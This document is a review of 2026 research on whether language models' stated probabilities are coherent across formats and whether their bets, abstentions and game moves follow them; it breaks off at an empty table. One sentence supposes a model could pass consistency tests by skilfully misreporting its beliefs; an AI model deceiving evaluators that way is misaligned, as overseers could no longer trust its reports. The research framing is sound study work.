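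Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether models obey a rule that people often break: two statements cannot be more likely to be true together than either is alone. One item described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, asking for all the probabilities in one call instead of separate calls lowered the probability of the combined statement, relative to that of its less likely part, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. This does not necessarily mean fewer contradictions, because Claude and one of the Gemini settings already obeyed the rule on average in separate calls.

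### One estimate or several

A developer who distrusts a single answer may ask a model for several estimates, with a weight for each, and average them. For Tomasz, averaging made almost no difference. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked directly. In another call, it gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, whose weighted average was 1.925%.

The format mattered much more in problems that required a calculation. Jhang gave four other models two types of problem with known answers. In one type, the models had to update a probability based on evidence, and in the other, they had to combine the success rates of two groups. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

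| Form of answer | Updating on evidence | Combining two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for several estimates increased errors on one task and reduced them on the other. Asking for weights as well increased errors on both. When Jhang ignored the weights and took a plain average of the same estimates, the errors changed by less than a tenth of a point, so the request for weights must have made the estimates themselves worse.

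Asking for several estimates can also make a model less certain than it should be. In another experiment, the prompt said that an event had happened and then asked for its probability. When asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single one, GPT-OSS-120B gave answers about 10 points further below 100%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers were about 4 points closer to 100%.

The format also affects how much a model changes its probability when it gets new information. Wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely. Jhang (2026) tested updates like this in *Hearsay or Fact?*, using 15 model configurations. In all 15, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale, by 7 to 39 percentage points. It also usually made the models respond less to the news, by as much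 as 13.7 points. The dataset records only whether each piece of news should raise or lower the probability, not by how much, so the results don't show which format produced the more appropriate change.

### Words instead of numbers

People would often rather hear that something is "likely" than that it has a 72% chance. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested whether 19 models could translate between verbal and numerical probabilities. They gave each model a number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate call what number the phrase stood for.

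GPT-5.5 ended up an average of 4.5 points from the original number, and Llama 3 8B an average of 27.7 points. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points. Some error is unavoidable because a model with a limited vocabulary has to round. With k evenly spaced values, the average rounding error is 25/k, or 1.7 points for the 15 values that GPT-5.5 used.

The probabilities the models assigned to "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96% on average, compared with 85% in earlier studies of people. A total below 100% is not incoherent, because the probabilities for the two words need not add up to 100%. Differences between models and people may matter more in practice. The models put "possible" at about 51% on average and people put it at about 37%, so a reader may infer a lower probability from the word than the model assigns to it.

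A model can use words for uncertainty inconsistently even if it defines them consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets and express any uncertainty in words. They then sampled more answers to each question and measured the model's confidence in a statement as the share of new answers that did not contradict it.

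For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a phrase in one dataset predicted the confidence behind that phrase on new questions from the same dataset with an average error of 11 points. On questions from other datasets, the error was 26 points. "Likely" may therefore mean something different in an answer about medicine than in an answer about history. Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order across datasets, but partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. Excluding unhedged answers lowered the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27.

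How models reason with words like "probably" and "might" also depends on the form of the question. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models, most of them open. They told the models, for example, that Savir is probably going to be at a party, and asked whether it is true that he might be there. In other versions, they asked whether this was correct, whether it followed, or whether it was false. Most models leaned towards "yes" or "no" regardless of which answer was correct. Only nine did better than chance both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no".

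Accuracy changed by up to 64 percentage points depending on how the question expressed a negation, for example as "incorrect" or "not correct". Some of this may reflect ordinary conversation, where people often ask "Is it not correct that...?" expecting a "yes". Hasan and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Imannezhad and colleagues, in which GPT-5's numerical judgments were largely coherent. However, that study used a different model and a single prompt format, so the contrast does not show that numerical judgments are more reliable than verbal ones.

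### How training could produce format dependence

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that a model can be incoherent across formats because it has learned to predict text perfectly. Suppose half of its training text comes from an author who says the bridge will open and half from one who says it will not. The first author writes formally 80% of the time, and the second writes casually 80% of the time. A perfect predictor will give an 80% chance that the bridge opens when the question is formal and a 20% chance when it is casual. If the model trades at these probabilities, a trader can ask casually and buy a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge opens for 20 cents, then ask formally and sell an identical ticket for 80 cents, making 60 cents whether or not the bridge opens.

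The model has made no mistake as a predictor of text, because style is evidence about who is writing, but a user who happens to write formally gives it no evidence about the bridge. Training on more text of the same kind would not help, because ordinary training never compares the answers to one question asked in two styles.

Dragonevskiy found that models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters stated probabilities that were close to coherent within one format. Across formats, or between a statement and its negation, the probabilities were inconsistent enough that a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

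### Coherence, accuracy and belief

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still useless. Someone who always gives each of three labels a one-third probability of being right and a two-thirds probability of being wrong is consistent but uses no information from the item. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Dragonevskiy ran into this problem when training a model to avoid contradictions. Penalizing the profit that a trader could make from the model's probabilities for statements and their negations cut that profit about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model's answers became uninformative. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed this. Among the models without this training, the 7-billion-parameter one appeared coherent partly because it was almost certain about most items, and answers of 100% for a statement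 and 0% for its negation add up to 100% even when the statement is false.

Coherence has some connection to accuracy, because incoherent probabilities can always be replaced with coherent ones that have a smaller squared error whatever happens. For example, the answers of 70% that the bridge will open and 50% that it won't could be changed to 60% and 40%. The sum of the squared errors would then fall from 0.34 to 0.32 if the bridge opens, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't.

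A contradiction can also be a sign that an answer is unreliable. In every model Potash tested, larger gaps were associated with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly automatic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. A user cannot tell from the gap alone which answer to trust. Where Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers were far apart, the probability implied by its separate judgments was usually closer to the truth, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer was more accurate on average.

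None of these tests shows that a model believes its answers. Past frequencies always sum to 100%, so a model that copied the share of returns in each range from the prompt would give coherent forecasts without any view about the stock. Incoherence does not prove that a model lacks a belief either. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance of a blockade and an 88% chance of no blockade, but it could still have a single estimate that at least one of these answers misreports.

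## Whether models bet and act on the probabilities they state

A model's stated probabilities could be perfectly coherent, leaving no room for a Dutch book, and still not guide its decisions. A user who reads "60% likely" will probably assume that the model would use that figure when deciding whether to place a bet, look something up or decline to answer. Experimenters usually test whether a model's decisions match its stated probabilities by asking for the probability in one call and the decision in another.

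### From a probability to a bet

A bet that wins r points or loses 1 point is worth taking, on average, if the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1). At odds of 2 to 1, this threshold is one third. Suppose a model states a 60% chance that the bridge will open by June and then declines a bet on it at 2 to 1. By its own estimate, it has turned down an average gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points. If the prompt told it to maximize its average points, the two answers are inconsistent. If the prompt left the goal open, the model might be averse to risk, but ordinary risk aversion can only explain refusing large bets. A person whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth should accept this bet for any stake up to about three-quarters of everything they own. With $100, they should accept a stake of $1 or $70 but refuse one of $80.

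Caution also can't explain betting on the wrong side. A cautious person with no other stake in the bridge may bet less, or not at all, but has no reason to take a side that loses money on average. A bet on the wrong side is therefore stronger evidence of a mismatch than a refusal to bet.

In a prediction market, the price sets the threshold. If a ticket that pays $1 for Yes costs 25 cents, the buyer risks 25 cents to win 75, so r is 3 and the threshold is 25%. A bettor should bet on Yes if their probability is above the threshold and on No if it is below.

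### Bets against the model's own forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) had seven models bet on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

The researchers measured each model's confidence in two ways. They asked it to analyse the question and state a probability. They also asked it to answer with one letter, T or F, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. In a separate call, they gave the model an imaginary $100 and the market's probability, told it to form its own estimate, and required it to bet. One version of the prompt asked the model to maximize its average winnings, and the other gave it a logarithmic utility function.

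Under every measure and goal tested, each model bet on the side its confidence implied at most 79% of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet on the wrong side most of the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the ideal bet than betting nothing would have been.

These models could usually turn a probability into a bet when the probability was obvious. In a warm-up with a fair coin, the market probability of heads was 25% or 75%, and every model except Gemma 2 9B bet on the right side both times. GPT-4o and the two Gemini 2.5 models also named exactly the right amount to bet.

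Some of the mismatch on real questions may be noise. The model forms a new estimate when it bets, so if its first estimate is 47%, the market's is 45% and its second is 43%, it will bet against its first estimate. But random changes should put at most about half the bets on the wrong side, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than that. Seeing the market's probability doesn't explain this well either. A sensible forecaster might move from 70% towards a market price of 40%, but would have no reason to go below it.

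The prompt may have caused some of the errors. The sample prompt in Pal and colleagues' paper includes a worked example in which the trader's estimate is ten points above the market and the correct bet is $18.30 on Yes. A model that followed the example too closely would favour Yes whatever it had forecast. It would also choose the same side under both goals, and the models' choices of side correlated at around 90% between the two. Repeating the experiment with an example that bets on No would test this.

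### Searching and standing firm

In two further experiments, Pal and colleagues checked only whether a model acts more cautiously when it is less confident, without assuming any particular threshold.

In the first, models answered 400 trivia questions. In a separate conversation, they got the same questions and a search tool that would give the right answer, with instructions to use the tool only if unsure. The researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of questions the model answered without searching. A model that always searches more when it is less confident scores 1. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and two were close to zero: Mistral Small's when it stated its confidence, and Llama 3.1 8B's when the researchers measured confidence from word probabilities.

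In the second test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether the model kept it. A consistent model should abandon answers more often when it was unsure about them. For the three open models, the researchers also measured confidence by sampling 100 new answers and counting how many agreed with the original. The table shows the rank correlation between confidence and keeping the answer, averaged over four sets of questions.

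| Model | Using word probabilities | Using repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | Not measured |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | Not measured |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | Not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | Not measured |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The way confidence is measured can reverse the conclusion. On one set of factual questions, Llama's correlation was −0.89 when confidence was measured from word probabilities and 0.64 when it was measured from repeated answers, although its decisions to give way were the same in both analyses. A low score may mean that the experimenter measured the wrong kind of confidence. Pal and colleagues accept this as one plausible explanation of their results. The other explanation they consider is that models have no fixed confidence to act on.

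Better calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17 across the experiments, though this is a rough estimate because there were only seven models. In the user-challenge experiment, telling the open models to end their answers with a percentage raised their average consistency, measured with repeated answers, by 0.19.

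### Answering under penalties

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, took away λ points for a wrong one, and gave 0 for abstaining. Answering was therefore a bet with a stake of λ and a prize of 1. A model with confidence c gains c − (1 − c) × λ points on average by answering, so it should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

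The models almost never abstained as the penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points, and their stated confidence barely changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%. Even if that confidence were accurate, answering would lose an average of 0.21 points per question at a penalty of 10, and more than 10 points at a penalty of 100. At penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' decisions to answer or abstain on this exam matched what their stated confidence implied between 12% and 62% of the time.

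Risk aversion makes this harder to explain, because a cautious model should abstain more often than the threshold requires. Vague instructions don't seem to be the cause either, because telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer changed almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues then had software apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence, overriding the model's own decision. Every model scored better. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 nano's exam score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but failed to use it. However, a program that abstained on every question would have scored 0, higher than any of the ten models scored even with the software. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from abstaining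 more, regardless of how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence as a sign of commitment

Models do withhold answers in other settings, and their stated confidence is a good guide to which ones they withhold. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, without telling them they could later withdraw their answers. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know" instead. The models withheld between 4% and 83% of their answers, depending on the model and the questions.

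Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would show or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The chance that a shown answer had higher stated confidence than a withheld one was, on average, 0.16 greater than the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Word probabilities predicted the model's decisions about as well as they predicted correctness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports that stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even after controlling for word probabilities.

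The gap can appear even if stated confidence reflects only the chance of being right. Suppose a model states 60% confidence in half its answers and 80% in the rest, is right at those rates, and withholds every answer below 70%. Its confidence then predicts its decisions perfectly, with a score of 1. But it scores only 0.62 for predicting correctness, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 80% answers are wrong.

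To rule this out, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence whatever the answer's word probability could predict. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median score 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If it had contained further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both. The argument is less secure for the four reasoning models, because the word probability of their final answer misses much of the uncertainty. Their stated confidence predicted correctness better than word probability did in four of seven comparisons.

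Kumaran also found that a simple classifier could predict from Gemma 4 31B's internal state whether it would withhold its answer. The state was taken just after the model had answered, before the prompt mentioned withholding. The classifier scored 0.94 at predicting this decision, but only about 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was right.

These findings depend only on the order of the confidences, so they are compatible with the penalty experiment. If a model always withholds its least confident 5% of answers, its confidences get a perfect score for predicting its decisions, whether the penalty for a mistake is a tenth of a point or 100 points. Wang and colleagues tested whether the cut-off moves with the penalty, and it hardly moved.

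### Two tests for any utility function

Outside such experiments, nobody tells a model how much each kind of mistake matters. A doctor who treats patients with a 5% chance of illness and one who waits until the chance is 60% may both be acting on their beliefs, because they may weigh missed illnesses and needless treatments differently. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that work whatever those weights are and allow for some randomness in the choices.

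The tests covered four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one call, a model stated the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5 with different reasoning settings attempted all four problems, for a total of 16 combinations.

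#### Does the action reveal anything more?

A model passes the first test if, among patients with the same stated probability, its decisions carry no further information about who is ill. For example, a model might give each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, then diagnose it in 40 of them and rule it out in the other 60. If 45% of the first group and 20% of the second are ill, the stated 30% is right for the patients as a whole, but the model's decisions have separated patients who are more likely to be ill from those who are less likely, which its stated probabilities did not do.

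An agent that acts only on the stated probability could not do this. Its preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, so it has the same chance of choosing each action for all 100 patients, and any difference between the two groups must be due to luck.

All 16 combinations failed. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the prediction error on average, and the results of the second test.

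| Model | Reduction in error from adding the action | Problems on which it clearly passed the second test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The failures were small on average for the strongest models, but they varied a lot. For heart disease, adding the action reduced the error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22.4% for DeepSeek R1.

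Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that fails this test as having more information than it reports. The agent need not be concealing anything, since noise or rounding in its reports would have the same effect. If a model states a 30% chance for each of two patients, but its decisions reflect 35% for one and 25% for the other, its actions will reveal the difference. Averaging several stated probabilities for each patient would reduce the noise but would not correct habitual rounding.

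#### Do choices shift steadily with the probability?

An agent that acts at random passes the first test because its actions carry no information. The second test requires that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the agent shifts towards actions worth more when the patient is ill.

When the condition is present, diagnosing it is presumably worth the most and ruling it out the least, but where deferring falls between them depends on the agent. The test therefore checks whether any set of values makes the average value of the model's choices rise with its stated probability. For example, a model might rule out the condition 80% of the time and defer 20% of the time when it states a low probability. At middling probabilities, it rules the condition out 30% of the time, defers 60% and diagnoses it 10%. At high probabilities, it defers 20% of the time and diagnoses the condition 80%.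 With values of 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing, the averages are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, which rise at each step, so the model passes. A model that rules out the condition at low and high probabilities but diagnoses it in between fails, because no set of values makes its averages rise throughout.

Yamin and colleagues divided the stated probabilities into five groups and looked for the values that made the smallest step as large as possible. That step was clearly above zero in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, including all four for diabetes, they could not rule out a step of zero, which would mean that the choices never moved the wrong way but did not always move the right way. The remaining combination, Llama on fever, clearly failed.

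An agent that passes both tests behaves just like a roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. But a model could pass without holding those beliefs, for instance if it were skilled enough at deliberately misreporting what it believes. Models that did well on these two tests of consistency between probabilities and actions also did not always give probabilities that were consistent with one another.

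### Beliefs and moves in games

Card games allow a similar test at every move, because the best move depends on the opponent's cards. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. If the opponent then bets a chip, calling costs one chip and can win the three in the pot, so a player should call if the chance of having the better card is above 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. A player who puts that chance at 60% and folds makes the same mistake as the model that declined the bet on the bridge.

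In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on Kuhn poker and four other games. At every decision, they asked the model for a move in one call and for probabilities over the opponent's hidden cards or position in another. Between 39% and 53% of the moves were best responses to the stated probabilities. Random moves would have been best responses about 37% of the time, because some games offer few moves and several can be equally good.

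Some of the models' moves never changed with the situation, so their agreement with any belief was a coincidence. Kingston and colleagues excluded the games and opponents where this happened in at least half of the decisions. In the rest, Qwen2.5 14B's moves agreed with its beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance and Mistral Nemo's 17 points more often, but OLMo 2 13B's agreed 4 points less often than chance. The prompts may account for some of the remaining mismatch. The belief prompt described an opponent whose play nobody could exploit, while the move prompt did not describe the opponent at all, so a model that assumed a weaker opponent when choosing its move would look inconsistent.

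Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured how mismatches between a model's beliefs and its actions affect its earnings in a game. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B played repeatedly against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers estimated each model's belief about the opponent from its internal state and calculated the best response to that belief. That response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

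That figure overstates the problem, because a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would also earn slightly less than the best response. But Llama achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play. The pattern was the same with beliefs the models stated in words. One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models usually chose the better action when it was labeled A, but did so much less reliably when it was labeled B. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly disappeared when there were two actions, but returned when there were three.

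The prompt in this experiment required the models to reply with a single letter. Giving models time to reason may narrow the gap between belief and action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), where beliefs were again decoded from the models' internal states, reasoning reduced the average gap by 37% to 44%.

### When the belief and the action share a reply

Models do much better if they write down a belief and act on it immediately. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B on games that require predicting an opponent. In one game, each player asks for an amount between 50 and 70 and receives it. A player also receives a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for asking for exactly 1 less. If the opponent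 asks for 70, the best request is 68. If the opponent expects that and asks for 68, the best request is 66, and so on.

When the prompt described how many steps ahead the opponent reasoned, the models' moves followed the predictions in their reasoning almost exactly, at every depth from 1 to 10. Sonnet often reasoned one step too few, but it still played the best response to the move it mistakenly predicted.

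The link between predictions and actions weakened when the models had to infer the opponent's strategy from 30 past moves. If those moves were fairly random, predictions and actions did not match at any level. If the moves were consistent, they matched except at the shallowest and deepest levels. At the deepest level, the models identified the opponent almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they made the move of a player who doesn't think about the opponent at all. In the request game, this meant asking for 70 instead of 50.

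These results don't show that the model would make the same prediction in a separate call. A model that has just written "the opponent will ask for 68" only has to subtract 2 to act on that prediction. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* asks for probabilities and decisions in separate prompts, and finds that more capable models come closer to acting on the probability they state and the rule they are given.

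A model's stated probability and its bet can be hard to compare even when both are in the same reply. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four chatbots forecast all 104 matches and bet up to $100 on each. All four picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, but they bet very differently. The correlation between confidence and stake was 0.85 for Grok and −0.20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

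A bet should depend on how a model's probability compares with the one implied by the odds. Suppose a model gives a favourite a 70% chance when the odds imply 72%, and an outsider a 25% chance when the odds imply 20%. It should back only the outsider. Claude did stake more on unlikely results that it considered underpriced, which may look irrational if its probabilities are considered alone. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with the difference between its own probability and the market's. Claude lost 18% of the money it staked and Grok made a profit of 10%, but a model can lose money by acting faithfully on poor probabilities.

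## Fitting one hidden scale to many answers

If a model states a 60% chance and then refuses a bet at 2 to 1, its two answers do not match, but we cannot tell from the mismatch which of them better predicts its next answer. Researchers can avoid choosing between them by treating both as imperfect measurements of one hidden number. A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer almost never show the same figure, yet anyone who has seen a few pairs of readings can predict one from the other. Similarly, a model's bets and stated probabilities may reflect a single estimate on different scales.

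To test whether one hidden scale can account for the answers to many questions, researchers assume that each case, such as a patient, has a single unknown number. They use some of the cases to estimate how the answer to each question depends on that number. For each remaining case, they estimate the number from some of the answers and check how well it predicts the others. If the answers have nothing in common, the predictions will be no better than guesses.

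### One latent belief and sixteen prompts

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder, applies this method to uncertain facts. The hidden number z is a latent belief, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that the researchers infer from many answers. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, they assume that

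log-odds of saying yes = b × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t).

Here t is the threshold, the value of the latent belief z at which the model answers yes half the time, and b is how sharply its answers change around t. With t = 30% and b = 2, the model recommends screening 25% of the time when z is 20% and 84% of the time when z is 50%. With b = 10, it almost never recommends screening at 20% and almost always does at 50%. Each decision prompt has its own t and b. Stated probabilities must average to z, which ties the hidden scale to ordinary probabilities.

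Smolin and Wilder require b to be positive, so that a higher belief always makes a yes more likely. They also assume that z is the only thing linking a model's answers about the same case. Without limits like these, a good fit would mean little, because one number with enough decimal places can encode any list of answers.

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases were people in a US health survey who might have chronic kidney disease. The social cases were transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. The scientific cases were survey experiments, and the model had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average outcome. Each case came with 16 prompts.

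| Type of question | Prompts | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 1 | What is the probability that this patient has the disease? |
| Verbal scale | 1 | How likely is it, from "very unlikely" to "very likely"? |
| Range | 1 | Which of these five ranges contains the probability? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Instructed threshold | 4 | Screen the patient if the probability is at least 20%. |
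| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not. |
| Cost of errors | 4 | Missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient. |

The researchers measured success by concordance, the chance that the prediction correctly orders two patients about whom the model gave different answers. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. These figures cover both predicting the 13 decisions from the three probability questions and predicting the probability answers from the decisions. Weaker models scored much lower.

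In a harder test, the researchers predicted answers for a decision prompt type and domain that they had not used to fit the model. They could no longer estimate a separate threshold for each prompt, so they used the threshold that the prompt implied. Concordance stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, but predictions for weaker models became considerably worse. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves barely changed the main results.

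The prompts probably helped, because all of them asked the model to reason before answering, and 12 of the 13 decisions mentioned a probability, odds or relative costs. A capable model would naturally estimate a probability and apply the rule. The answers could then fit a single latent belief because the model works out a similar estimate in every call.

For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the improvement in prediction over guessing that the researchers got from all the other answers together. For instance, if guessing gives a concordance of 0.50, the other answers together give 0.90, and the stated probability alone gives 0.87, the share is 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The weaker models' stated probabilities were a much poorer guide to their other answers.

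Smolin and Wilder also applied Yamin and colleagues' first test, which checks whether decisions reveal anything more about the true outcome. For the most capable models, the average violation was below 5% of the outcome's frequency. However, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision under test, so this version is easier to pass than one based on the stated probability alone.

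### The same payoffs in three framings

For anyone who wants the best average result, the last three rows of the table describe the same decision, which is to act if the probability is above 20%. Comparing framings with identical payoffs can separate a change in belief from a change in the threshold. The researchers used four sets of these framings, with thresholds from 5% to about 33%, and estimated the threshold each model actually used in each framing.

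The strongest models' thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three framings. Weaker models' thresholds differed from the instructed ones and from one another, and were often higher when the prompt described a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the higher threshold for bets.

Suppose a model screens patients when its latent belief is above 33%, as instructed, but accepts the equivalent bet only above 50%. It will screen a patient at 40% but refuse to bet that the same patient is ill. Those two answers conflict if the goal is the best average score. But the model still bets on the patients it considers most likely to be ill, so its bets and its screening decisions predict each other well. Concordance depends only on the order of the cases, so it cannot detect a shifted threshold.

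### One model, many lines of reasoning

To measure how much a model's stated probability varies with its reasoning, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages about each of 30 cases per domain. The prompt asked how likely the event was but did not ask for a number. They then sampled five stated probabilities after each passage, or 25 per case.

About half the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the passages. If the 25 answers about a patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an even split would mean about 7 points between passages and another 7 among answers that followed the same passage. This is compatible with the high consistency that Orth and colleagues found across runs, because their measure also counted differences between statements. A model can reliably separate high-risk from low-risk patients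 even if its exact figure for each patient depends on the reasoning it writes that time.

The researchers distinguish the model, meaning its trained weights, from an instance, meaning the model given a particular text. Answers that followed one passage helped predict answers that followed another passage about the same case, so instances of a model tend to have similar latent beliefs. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same passage.

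When experimenters ask a model for a probability in one call and a bet in another, they compare two instances, and part of any mismatch may come from differences in the instances' reasoning. They can remove that part by sampling both answers after the same passage of reasoning.

### Scales built from choices

A latent belief has a natural scale from 0 to 1, but values don't, so researchers usually construct one from pairwise choices. Brocai and Becker did this for pairs of texts with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength and uses only the gap between two strengths to predict how often the stronger option wins. A gap of 1 means that it wins 73% of the time. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C and should beat it 88% of the time. The model can therefore predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made, and wrong predictions are evidence against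 a single scale.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model, in which an option's utility varies from one choice to the next. Each time, the chooser draws a utility for each option from a bell curve and picks the higher one. If the curves have averages μ and standard deviations σ, the probability of choosing A over B is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In this version, the value of some options can be more uncertain than that of others. Suppose A's average is 1 above B's. If both standard deviations are 0.2, A wins more than 99.9% of the time. If B's is 3 instead, A wins only 63% of the time.

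In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's model to choices by 23 language models, all from early 2025 or before. The models had to choose which of two outcomes they preferred, with no ties allowed. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent.

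In larger models, the fitted utilities more accurately predicted choices left out of the fit. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were a coin flip.

The scale also extended to other kinds of question. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 roughly matched the weighted average over individual candidates. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but in many cases the free answer and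 the scale disagreed.

In the researchers' best-known result, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly, and they present its choices as evidence of values that direct questions miss.

The ten-to-one ratio depends heavily on the assumption that the utility of saving N lives in a country is a × ln(N) + b. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives that have equal utility. If both countries have the same a, that rate is exp((gap in b) / a), so with a = 0.5, a gap of 1.15 produces a rate of about ten to one. The less a model's choices respond to the number of lives, the smaller a becomes, and the more a slight lean towards one country inflates the rate. A small tie-breaking habit in forced choices could therefore look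 like a shocking moral judgment.

### How coherent orderings can form a cycle

A mixture of coherent orderings can produce a cycle of majority choices that no single utility scale can reproduce. This can happen when a model compares apartments by one criterion at a time and the criterion varies from call to call.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
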